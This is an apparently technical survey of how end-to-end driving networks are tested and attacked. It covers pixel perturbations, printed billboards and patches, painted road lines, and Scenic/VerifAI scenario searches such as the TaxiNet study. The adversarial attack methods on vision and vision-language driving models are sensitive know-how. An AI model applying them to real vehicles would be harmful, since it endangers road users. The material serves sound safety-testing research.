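Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked networks that control both steering and speed. For each short driving video, they searched for one pattern to add to every frame, meant to make the network steer right and accelerate. On simulated videos, where the pattern could change each pixel value by at most two grey levels, it moved the steering angle of the CILRS network by 29.2° on average. The angle moved by more than 3.5° on 96% of frames and by more than 28° on 45%, so the success rate depends heavily on the tolerance.

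A single sign step with the same budget changed CILRS's steering output by only 1.0°. However, the step used a combined objective, and it raised the speed output by 10.8 km/h, about half the increase from the repeated attack. The single step seems to have acted mostly on speed, so the steering change alone is not a fair measure of how much repeating the step helps.

Another baseline computed a separate pattern for each frame and reached 16.6°, while a single pattern for the whole video reached 22.2° with the same objective and budget. An ideal frame-by-frame search would do at least as well as the single pattern, because it could use that pattern on every frame. The actual search evidently stopped far short of the maximum, which shows that an attack can give a very loose lower bound on it.

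The attack was much weaker on MotionTransformer, which Zhang and colleagues tested on real videos. The average deviation was 3.5° even with five grey levels. They suggest this network was harder to mislead because it also takes in optical flow, a record of how things move between frames, which they did not alter.

Many current systems output a path instead of an angle. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score ready-made paths and pick the highest-scoring one. Three of the planners score thousands of paths, and the fourth scores a small set. Picking the top path gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in the scores usually doesn't change which path is picked. The attack therefore follows the gradient of an average of all the paths, weighted towards those with higher scores. It uses PGD on the front camera image, with 20 steps of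 two grey levels and a limit of eight per pixel. A pixel can reach that limit in four steps, which leaves 16 for reversing changes that no longer help.

They compared two objectives under this budget. One raises the error that the planner was trained to minimise, and the other favours paths that rush forward, swerve or brake suddenly. The table gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision.

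| Planner | No attack | PGD on training error | PGD towards unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

With the weaker objective, GTRS-Dense looks almost immune to collisions, so a tester who tried only that attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The number of steps also matters. In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 32% after five steps to 61% after 50. A check for jerky motion would not catch every bad path either. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that paths under PGD often stay smooth while drifting steadily further from the intended route.

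Vision-language-action models turn images into a path and text, such as an explanation of the manoeuvre. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked such models using gradients from only the Transformer that processes the image. To keep the images looking natural, they altered the internal values of an image generator instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. They report large losses in driving performance. They also report that the altered images work on other models with a Transformer, whereas Deng and colleagues found the opposite for the contest networks.

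Ordinary noise has a much smaller effect. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes a test of Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion weights, on 1,996 real driving clips with added noise, fog and changes of brightness. With the same number of clips and corruptions, *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that each extra 10 units of noise strength adds roughly 0.05 metres to the path error. An increase from the weakest noise (10) to the strongest (70) would then add about 0.3 metres, although the strongest is far more visible than any eight-level attack. This fits the calculation above, in which random changes mostly cancel.

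### DeepBillboard: one picture for a whole approach

To apply a pattern made for a single frame, an attacker needs access to the car's camera feed, and the pattern covers everything in view, including the sky. A printed picture beside the road requires no such access, but it has to work while its apparent size, angle and colour change as the car approaches.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, searched for one billboard design Δ that works across all the frames of a drive:

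maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is frame i, yᵢ is its reference angle, and L measures the steering error. The projection pᵢ places the design where the billboard appears in that frame, at the right size and slant.

The team first filmed drives past a billboard in one plain colour with contrasting corners. The corners give its position in each frame, and the plain colour shows how the light and the camera shift colours. The program then takes a small batch of frames, computes the gradient for each one, and keeps only the k most influential pixels within the billboard, so that changes from different frames overlap less. It maps these changes back onto the flat design. Where several frames produce different changes to one spot, the program can take the largest, add them up, or choose the one that most increases the total steering error. It keeps the new design if the total error rises,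 and occasionally keeps a worse one to escape a local maximum.

A printer cannot reproduce every colour. For each pixel of the design, the program multiplies together the distances from the pixel's colour to each printable colour. The product is zero if the colour is printable, and the search favours designs where the sum of these products over all pixels is low.

In digital tests on seven scenes and four steering networks, the average steering deviation reached 41.93° in the worst case. The lowest averages, starting at 0.44°, came from a DAVE variant trained on images cropped to the road surface, which reduces a billboard's influence. For the physical test, the team put a six-by-four-foot billboard beside a straight campus road and drove past it at 20 miles per hour. They made two designs for each kind of light, one to turn the steering left and one to turn it right.

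| Light and direction | Average deviation predicted from training videos | Measured with the printed board | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

Zhou and colleagues write that in many cases the measured value is only slightly below the prediction, but the printed boards kept between 32% and 77% of the predicted effect. At the threshold of 19.8°, a car at this speed would drift one metre in a third of a second if it moved off at that angle immediately. By this measure, 268 of 900 frames counted as dangerous. However, a person was driving the car, and the team ran the network on the recorded video afterwards.

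### PhysGAN and later patches

DeepBillboard's designs look like abstract patterns. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) is designed to produce a sign that still looks like an ordinary advertisement. It trains one network to generate the sign and another to tell it apart from the original. The generator learns to fool the second network while increasing the steering error over a clip of 20 frames. The steering networks, including a version of DAVE-2, also take 20 frames at a time.

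Kong and colleagues then printed the signs and filmed drives past them. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to root mean squared errors, in degrees.

| Sign beside the road | DAVE-2 | Cg23 | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysGAN | 8.6° | 10.0° | 9.4° |
| RP2, designed from a single scene | 4.8° | 5.0° | 5.7° |
| Random noise | 1.6° | 1.6° | 1.2° |
| Original sign | 1.5° | 1.5° | 1.8° |

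The gap between PhysGAN and RP2 supports designing an attack for many frames at once, though the two methods differ in other ways. The paper's introduction describes PhysGAN as misleading the "average steering angle" by up to 21.85° in digital tests and 19.17° in physical ones, but its result tables list these figures as the largest errors on any single frame. With the sign that produced the 19.17° error, the error stayed below 3° on 12 of the first 13 frames and grew only as the car came close. The team had trained DAVE-2 on drives past the original sign on the same road, so the result may not hold for a network trained elsewhere.

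In a final test, a human driver imitated the network's errors at five miles per hour, holding each steering action for one second. The car reached the curb after 10 seconds with the PhysGAN sign, but not with the other signs. Because each frame's action lasted one second, each error affected the car's path for far longer than it would at a normal camera rate.

Later work also uses one pattern for many views. Bouzidi and colleagues designed a single patch for the backs and sides of nearby vehicles, and randomly rotated, shifted and scaled it during the search. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, about a third of the rate under the frame-by-frame pixel attack. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a camouflage pattern seen from a range of viewpoints can also make vision-language models give wrong driving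 commands.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested patches on complete driving programs in the simulator CARLA. The patches made the car stop with all three programs. Changing its steering was harder. With a program called TCP, the patch shifted where the network aimed, but a rule based on satellite positioning overrode the shift and kept the car in its lane. The car left the lane only when the team switched off that rule.

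## Describing a driving scene by parameters in a scenario language

The gradient attacks on single networks searched over thousands of pixel values, and most combinations of pixel values are not pictures of a road. A tester can instead vary a short list p of scene parameters, such as the time of day and the position of a parked car. A renderer R draws the image R(p), and the steering network f outputs f(R(p)). Each parameter has a name, so a person can read p as a description of the scene in which the network failed.

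Even a small parameter space can contain absurd scenes. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if a tester places twelve cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. So the tester must state which scenes are possible and how likely each one is. The team, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the programming language Scenic for this purpose. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it.

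### A short program

This example program uses the syntax of Scenic 3, the current major version. The first line is a placeholder for the library that connects Scenic to the tester's simulator.

```
model my_simulator.model

param time = VerifaiRange(6, 20)
param weather = Discrete({'clear': 3, 'rain': 1})

ego = new Car on road
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = new Car left of spot by Range(0.2, 1.0)

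require (distance to parked) < 30
require[0.5] (distance to parked) < 15
```

The two `param` lines set the light and the weather. Scenic passes their values to the simulator without interpreting them. Here the time is an hour between 6 and 20, and clear weather is three times as likely as rain.

The program places the ego, the car that carries the camera, at a random point on the road. It doesn't specify the ego's direction, so the ego faces the direction of traffic at that point by default. The next line picks a random point on the part of the curb visible from the ego. The program then places a second, parked car between 0.2 and 1 metre to the left of that point.

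That distance runs from the point to the side of the parked car, so the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model. Scenic works out such dependencies itself. In an ordinary programming language, the tester would have to choose the model, look up its width and calculate the centre's position.

Six numbers now describe the scene: the hour, the weather, two coordinates for the ego, one for the point along the curb and one for the gap. A library can add more parameters, so scenes can differ in properties that do not appear in the program's text. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, for example, each car also gets one of 13 models and a colour drawn from real-world statistics.

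A tester can use this program for a metamorphic test by changing only the hour and checking that the steering angle stays within ε. Because the simulator holds the exact position of the car and the road, the tester can instead let the network drive and measure how far the car strays from the lane centre, which removes much of the oracle problem.

### Constraints and rejected scenes

The first `require` line is a hard constraint, so the parked car is within 30 metres in every scene. The second is a soft constraint, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores, so it holds in at least half of the scenes. Suppose 20% of the scenes that satisfy the first constraint also have the car within 15 metres. Scenic enforces the second constraint on half of the scenes, and 20% of the other half satisfy it by chance, so 60% satisfy it overall.

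By default, Scenic also applies constraints that the tester did not write, for example that objects may not overlap. According to the release notes for Scenic 3.0, objects no longer have to be visible from the ego unless the program requires it, and the visibility test now accounts for objects that block the view. An old program can therefore produce a different set of scenes after an upgrade.

Scenic uses rejection sampling to satisfy the constraints. It draws a complete scene, checks every active constraint and starts again if one fails. If one draw in 40 passes, Scenic needs 40 draws on average, and if no scene can pass, it never finishes. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic also rules out some impossible positions before sampling, such as points too close to the edge of the road for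 a car to fit. Such pruning could reduce the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

Constraints also affect the failure rate A. Suppose a network fails on 10% of scenes with the parked car within 15 metres and on 1% of the others. Adding the soft constraint raises A from 2.8% to 6.4%, although the network is the same. A Scenic program at least records the distribution behind a failure rate, so another tester can inspect or rerun the program.

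### Letting an optimiser set a parameter

In the program above, `Range` draws the gap at random, but `VerifaiRange` lets an outside program choose the hour, which makes the hour an external parameter. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also titled *Scenic*, explain that an external parameter needs no fixed distribution, so a search can change how it picks values as results come in.

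According to Scenic's source code, the external sampler first chooses values for all the external parameters, and Scenic then draws everything else as usual. By default, the sampler spreads its values evenly over the range and does not use the results. Adding one line to the program switches to cross-entropy sampling, which shifts towards values that led to low scores.

A scene that breaks a constraint never reaches the simulator, so it has no score. Scenic reports a default score of 1 instead. The cross-entropy sampler treats this as a pass, so it does not direct the search toward rejected scenes. For other samplers that learn from scores, the tester has to choose a suitable value.

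Mixing the two kinds of parameter also makes the scores noisy. If the optimiser tries 8 o'clock and the network fails, the cause may be the hour or the position of the parked car, which Scenic drew at random. The optimiser needs either several runs at similar hours or control over both parameters to separate the two causes.

### How VerifAI connects program, simulator and requirement

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents the toolkit that supplies these samplers. A tester gives VerifAI a system to test, a description of its surroundings and a requirement. The description can be a Scenic program or a plain list of ranges. The tester must also run a simulator, which VerifAI treats as a black box.

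A sampler picks a point p and VerifAI sends it to the simulator, which sets up the scene and runs the system in closed loop. The simulator returns a record of what happened over time. A monitor scores this record against the requirement, and some samplers use the score to choose the next point. VerifAI stores failures in an error table with one column for each scene parameter.

The requirement concerns the whole vehicle because a requirement for the neural network alone is hard to write. A tester can require the car to keep a minimum distance from the traffic cones, but it is hard to define, pixel by pixel, what counts as a picture of a cone.

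Dreossi and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to steer around cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. The search could find this failure only because the team had made the vehicle's colour a parameter.

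### Turning a requirement into a number

VerifAI's requirements can use temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "always" and "eventually within 10 seconds". A plain reading of such a statement gives only true or false. VerifAI can also compute a number ρ, the robustness of the requirement on a given run. A positive ρ means that the run met the requirement, a negative ρ means that it did not, and the size of ρ measures by how much. (At exactly zero the run is on the boundary, and ρ alone does not settle the matter.)

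Take the requirement that a vehicle must always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Let d(t) be its sideways distance from the line at time t, in metres. The margin at that moment is 1.5 − |d(t)|, and "always" takes the smallest margin of the run:

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |d(t)|)

If the largest distance in a run is 0.6 metres, ρ is 0.9. At 1.4 metres ρ is 0.1, and at 2.3 metres it is −0.8. The first two runs both pass, but the second came much closer to failing. A search that uses ρ can distinguish these two runs and try more scenes like the second, which it could not do from the pass results alone.

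"Eventually" takes a maximum instead of a minimum. Suppose the vehicle may start well off the line but must come to within 1.5 metres of it within the first 10 seconds and then stay there. For each moment in those 10 seconds, the monitor finds the smallest margin from then on, and ρ is the largest of these values. The table shows this calculation for a run with one reading every five seconds.

| Time | Distance from line | Margin | Smallest margin from here on |
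|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 s | 2.5 m | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 s | 1.2 m | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 s | 0.8 m | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | 1.0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 s | 0.7 m | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 s | 0.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the first three rows count as starting moments, and the best of them gives ρ = 0.3, so the run passes. The same run would score −4.5 under the stricter "always" requirement. If the vehicle had drifted out to 2 metres at 20 seconds, the margin at that moment and ρ would both be −0.5.

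The robustness value depends on how the tester writes the requirement. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) found this in *ScenicRules*, where they wrote 19 driving rules as formulas or scores. One rule requires the car to stay on the drivable area and measures a violation by how much of the car lies outside. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so the score no longer guides a search. Chang and colleagues therefore added a term for the distance from the road. They also compared scoring a run by its worst moment with adding up all its violations, and warn that the choice can change which of two runs looks better. The centreline formula above uses the worst moment, so a single brief swerve can score worse than half a minute spent 1.6 metres off the line.

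### Boeing's TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, apply these parts together to TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. TaxiNet as a whole has the same task as the steering networks discussed so far, turning an image into a steering command, but its neural network does not output the command itself.

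Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. After a first round of tests, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this copy, which gave qualitatively the same results as the original.

The Scenic program varied the aircraft's two position coordinates, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The team had also tried a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it when it made almost no difference. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres along the runway, heading up to 30° away from the centreline's direction. The time of day was drawn uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. With probability two thirds, there was no rain and all six cloud types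 were equally likely. Otherwise, the program used only cloud types that can bring rain and set the rain between 25% and 100%, because the flight simulator, X-Plane, seemed to draw no rain below 25%.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing required staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but many runs started further out. The team therefore used the version of the requirement that allows 10 seconds to reach the line, and chose starting positions from which this was always possible.

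They then drew over 4,000 runs at random, without an optimiser. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. So A was 44.8% for this program, with a sampling error of less than two percentage points. A program limited to early mornings would have given a much higher rate.

### From failures to causes

The team plotted ρ against each scene parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light. It behaved much the same from most starting positions along the runway, but veered off completely when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where ρ fell to around −30. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

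At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Too much brightness could not explain the poor result under a clear sky at 2 pm, because the network did very well at noon, the brightest time. The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

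They tested this explanation with a new program that fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance swung up and down through the afternoon in the usual run, and switching off shadows removed the swings. This is much better evidence than a plot because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs. The explanations for the early morning and the runway crossing fit the images well, but the team didn't test either of them this way.

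The team also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading, and the controller then met the requirement in every scene that had failed. The failures therefore came from the network's estimates, not the controller.

### What the parameters make visible and what they leave out

An engineer can act on the finding that the aircraft's shadow causes the network to make errors, for example by collecting more afternoon images. The pixel changes from a gradient attack rarely suggest a remedy so directly. Fremont and colleagues had shown the same advantage in the original Scenic paper, using a network that detects cars in images. It had detected three cars where there was one, so only a third of its detections were correct. They generated variations of the scene in sets of 150 images. The share of correct detections rose to 80.3% when they varied the car's model and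 colour, but only to 50.5% when they varied just the background, so the car's appearance mattered more. Further variations suggested that the car's closeness and the angle of view also contributed to the error.

Even with named parameters, the cause of a failure can be unclear. In another experiment with the same kind of network, 85.7% of detections were correct on sunny images at noon and 72.8% on rainy images at midnight. The two test sets differ in both light and weather, so the drop could come from darkness, rain or the combination. The TaxiNet plots had a similar weakness. The effect of cloud depended on the hour, so a plot of ρ against cloud type alone could have hidden it.

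A search also cannot find failures that depend on things the program and simulator do not vary. All the TaxiNet runs used one runway, one camera position and one simulator, with no dirt on the lens and no other aircraft, so the 55.2% applies only to those conditions. In Grand Theft Auto V, testers could change a car's colour but not its shape, so they could not search for an unusually shaped trailer that confuses the network. A search could find a pattern like those of DeepBillboard only if the program had a parameter for the billboard's design.

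But a search over scene parameters can also find failures caused by things the program's author did not write down. The TaxiNet program did not mention shadows, but X-Plane computed the shadow from the time and the clouds, so varying those two parameters also moved the shadow, which nobody had thought of. A filter that darkens a finished photograph, as in DeepTest, could not have revealed this failure because it leaves every shadow where it was. The failures a search can find therefore depend partly on how much of the real world the simulator reproduces. The search can also find failures that exist only in simulation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the Scenic program itself to select matching scenes from real, labelled recordings, so that a tester can check whether the failure persists in them.

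Even six parameters are too many to cover completely. Ten values for each of the five continuous parameters, combined with all six cloud types, would give 600,000 runs, or about 208 days of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds each. The 4,000 random runs took about 33 hours of simulated time. They give a good estimate of the average failure rate but could easily miss a failure that needs a narrow combination of conditions.

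### Current languages and programs written by AI

Scenic is still used for driving tests. The ScenicRules benchmark combines Scenic programs with 19 rules ranked by priority. In one example with four rules, a collision counts as 8, while breaking all three other rules counts as 6. A search that minimises a plain sum of rule violations would not rank the rules this way.

The car industry also has a scenario standard, OpenSCENARIO, from the standards body ASAM. ASAM's chapter *9.1 Parameters* explains that a designer can declare parameters, restrict them to reasonable values and leave external software to choose among those values. A Scenic program and VerifAI divide the work in much the same way.

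Recent work has mostly tried to get language models to write the programs. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) collected 146 Scenic programs with English descriptions and tested 13 models on 30 further cases held back from that set. Eleven experts rated a selection of the models and put GPT-4o first. A much smaller model that runs locally reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. The paper also describes an earlier system for which 99.9% of the programs were valid Scenic but only 58.7% produced a working simulation. A grammatically correct program can still specify something impossible, such as a car where the map has no road.

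*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test of 123 scenarios from crash reports, United Nations vehicle regulations and a public driving contest. A language model writes each program piece by piece, with examples of Scenic code to follow. People then compared the simulated scenes with the descriptions.

| Method, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Programs that ran | Match with description, if it ran | Both combined |
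|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| NL2Scenic, the method of Bauerfeind and colleagues | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |

Without examples or instructions about the language, the same model produced no working programs at all. Newer models may well do better.

In the Chat2Scenic programs that ran, weather and time of day matched the description 96% of the time and the road 91%, but moving and stationary objects matched only 58% of the time. Such a system is therefore more reliable for varying the light on an empty road than for making a cyclist appear from behind a van. A program that fails to run does little harm because the tester notices, but one that runs with the cyclist in the wrong place yields a failure rate for a different scenario from the one described.

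## Searching scene parameters without gradients

An ordinary simulator returns a score for a scene but no gradient, so a search has to run scenes and use their scores to choose what to run next. With the robustness ρ as the score, a search for failures looks for scene parameters p that minimize ρ(p). Each run takes seconds or minutes, so the search time depends mainly on the number of runs. Search methods differ in how they use earlier scores, and therefore in what they assume about the landscape, which is how ρ varies with p.

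### Random and Halton sampling

Random sampling draws every scene from the same distribution, without using earlier scores or assuming anything about how scores vary with the scene parameters. If failures make up a share v of the distribution, the chance that n runs find none is (1 − v)ⁿ. With 4,000 runs, as in the TaxiNet study, this chance is about 2% when v is one in 1,000 and 67% when v is one in 10,000. The number of parameters can change this chance only by changing v, which it often does. If a failure requires each of k parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range, v is 10⁻ᵏ, and each additional parameter restricted in this way multiplies the number of runs needed by ten.

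Random draws also leave clusters and empty regions. A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly by giving each parameter its own prime number as a base. For run n, the program writes n in that base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point to get a fraction in the same base. In base 2, runs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 11, which become 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4 of the range. In base 3, they become 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9. If the first parameter is an hour between 6 and 20 and the second is a gap of 0.2 to 1 metre, the first three runs use 13:00 and 0.47 metres, 9:30 and 0.73 metres, and 16:30 and 0.29 metres.

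*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure of this evenness called star discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all regions, between the share of points in a region and that region's share of the space. Halton sequences keep it low, and Dreossi and colleagues found them effective for falsification. Their advantage shrinks as the number of parameters grows. For example, the 19th and 20th parameters use the prime bases 67 and 71, so in run n of the first 66, their values are n/67 and n/71 of the range. The two values rise almost together, so these runs never combine a high value of one parameter with a low value of the other.

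### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method changes the distribution as it goes. It draws a batch of scenes, runs them, keeps the few with the lowest scores (the elite), fits a new distribution to those and draws the next batch from it. Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, gives the refitting step for a normal distribution. The new mean μ and covariance C are simply those of the m elite scenes:

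μ = (1/m) Σ pᵢ  and  C = (1/m) Σ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Suppose the hour h is the only parameter and a steering network performs poorly in low sun, with ρ = 0.2·|h − 17| − 0.1. The network fails only between 16:30 and 17:30, where ρ is negative, but the search isn't given this interval. It starts with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 4, draws six values of h per round and keeps the three with the lowest ρ.

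| | Hours drawn (decimal) | Scores ρ | Elite | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 7, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 1.9, 1.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 14, 16, 18 | 16.0 | 1.63 |
| Round 2 | 13.5, 14.8, 15.6, 16.4, 17.2, 18.5 | 0.60, 0.34, 0.18, 0.02, −0.06, 0.20 | 15.6, 16.4, 17.2 | 16.4 | 0.65 |

In round 1 the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, so the standard deviation is 1.63. No scene in that round failed, but the scores still moved the search toward the late afternoon, and round 2 found a failure at 17.2. The chance that a single draw fails rose from 6% under the starting distribution to 20% after one round and 39% after two.

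The method works here because ρ slopes down towards the failure from every side. If the network also failed for ten minutes around 7:00, with normal scores on either side, the search would almost certainly miss it, because after round 2, 7:00 is more than 14 standard deviations from the mean. Moss says success requires a starting distribution wide enough to cover the space and enough runs to represent the landscape. He replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture of several, so the search can follow competing minima.

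More parameters require larger batches. A covariance matrix for k parameters is degenerate unless the elite has at least k + 1 scenes. If the search keeps a tenth of each batch as the elite, it needs at least 70 runs per round for six parameters and 510 for fifty. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) describes a standard version that needs fewer runs because it fits a separate variance to each parameter. This version cannot represent correlations between parameters, such as failures that need more cloud at later hours.

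### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each scene so that it needs fewer runs. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any scene not yet run, the model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the scenes already run. The search picks the scene with the most promising combination of the two, runs it and refits the model.

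A common rule for the choice is expected improvement. Let y be the severity to maximise (here −ρ), y* the highest value so far, m the prediction for a scene and s its standard deviation. With z = (m − y*)/s, the expected improvement is

(m − y*)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below z. Suppose y* is 1.0. A scene near the current best with m = 1.0 and s = 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.04. A scene in an unexplored corner with m = 0.8 and s = 0.4 has 0.08, so the search tries the corner although its predicted severity is lower.

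The model assumes that similar scenes get similar scores. It works well when scores vary smoothly, even with several local minima, but nearby scores don't reveal an abrupt failure confined to a narrow range of parameters. Refitting also slows down as runs accumulate, since the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs.

Poor model settings explain much of the difficulty Bayesian optimization has had with many parameters. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports a common belief that the method tends to fail beyond 15 or 20 variables, but gets results at or near the state of the art with 30 to 388 by changing how the model is initialised. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, get a similar gain with a model that assumes smoother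 functions as the number of dimensions grows. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) trace many failures to vanishing gradients during model fitting, and find that searching near good points suits high-dimensional problems.

In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that plain linear models match the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions. They first had to transform the space to keep the search away from the boundary. A linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner, so without the transformation a linear model would mostly propose scenes with parameters at the limits of their ranges.

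### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes. It selects those with the worst scores, combines pairs of them (crossover), randomly alters some values (mutation) and runs the offspring. Combining a dry scene at 17:00 with a gap of 0.3 metres and a rainy one at 8:00 with a gap of 0.9 metres might produce a rainy scene at 17:00 with a gap of 0.3 metres.

Crossover relies on values that are dangerous in one scene staying dangerous in another. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to reach the worst scene. Crossover works poorly when a failure depends on a pair of values, as with the cloud and the hour in the TaxiNet tests. A child that takes each value from either parent with equal chance gets both values from the same parent only half the time.

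An evolutionary search has no model to refit, so choosing the next scene takes little computation even with hundreds of parameters, and scenes can include categories such as car models. The number of scenes it tests is the population size times the number of generations, and both usually have to grow with the number of parameters. Corso and colleagues note that such searches lack convergence guarantees but can be effective in very large spaces, and cite their use on aircraft avoidance systems.

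### Black lines painted on the road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, searched for black lines on the road that would make a simulated car crash. A human driver would take such lines for skid marks. They mainly targeted a network that was supplied with the CARLA simulator and trained to imitate human driving. The network receives the camera image, the speed and a command such as "follow the lane", and controls steering, throttle and brake in closed loop.

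The researchers laid a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels over the road and drew lines on it. A single line has two parameters, position and rotation. A parallel pair adds a third, the gap between the lines, and two independent lines have four. The researchers first searched a grid of parameter values, running up to 16 simulators at once on eight graphics cards. The pairs caused more severe errors than single lines, and right turns were the easiest to disrupt.

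Of the 375 pairs of parallel lines the team tried on a right turn, the most reliable were rotated between 90° and 115°, and smaller gaps worked slightly better. In one case the network steered right at +0.58 on the clean road and left at −0.18 with the lines. The team traced the network's strongest internal activity back to the painted lines. This activity resembled what a curb produces on a left turn, so the network had probably treated the lines as a barrier.

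The extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), shows why grid search soon becomes impractical. At one fixed resolution, the team counted 375 patterns for a single line, 1,440 for a parallel pair and 12,960 for two independent lines. They estimated that testing all 12,960 would take about 45 days per driving scenario on one graphics card. Their figure of 20 to 40 seconds per run implies only three to six days, but that is still slow for four parameters.

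They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, with 400 random runs to set up the model and then 600 runs guided by it. Over the first 400 runs, it found about as many successful patterns as random search. Its total then rose above those of both random and grid search on left turns, right turns and straight roads.

The choice of objective strongly affected the results. The three candidates were the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view, the distance between the car's path and its path on the clean road, and the sum of the absolute differences in steering angle from the clean run. The table gives the share of the 600 guided runs in which the car entered the opposite lane, followed by the share with a collision.

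| Objective | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% | 24.5%, 9.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4%, 0% | 76.2%, 2.5% | 40.2%, 24.0% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8%, 0% | 77.3%, 7.5% | 100%, 95.2% |

The plain sum did badly on the straight road because the network corrects itself. If the lines push the steering by +0.3 for ten frames and the network then steers back at −0.3 for ten more, the sum is zero, but the absolute differences add up to 6. A tester using only the sum would have concluded that straight roads were almost safe.

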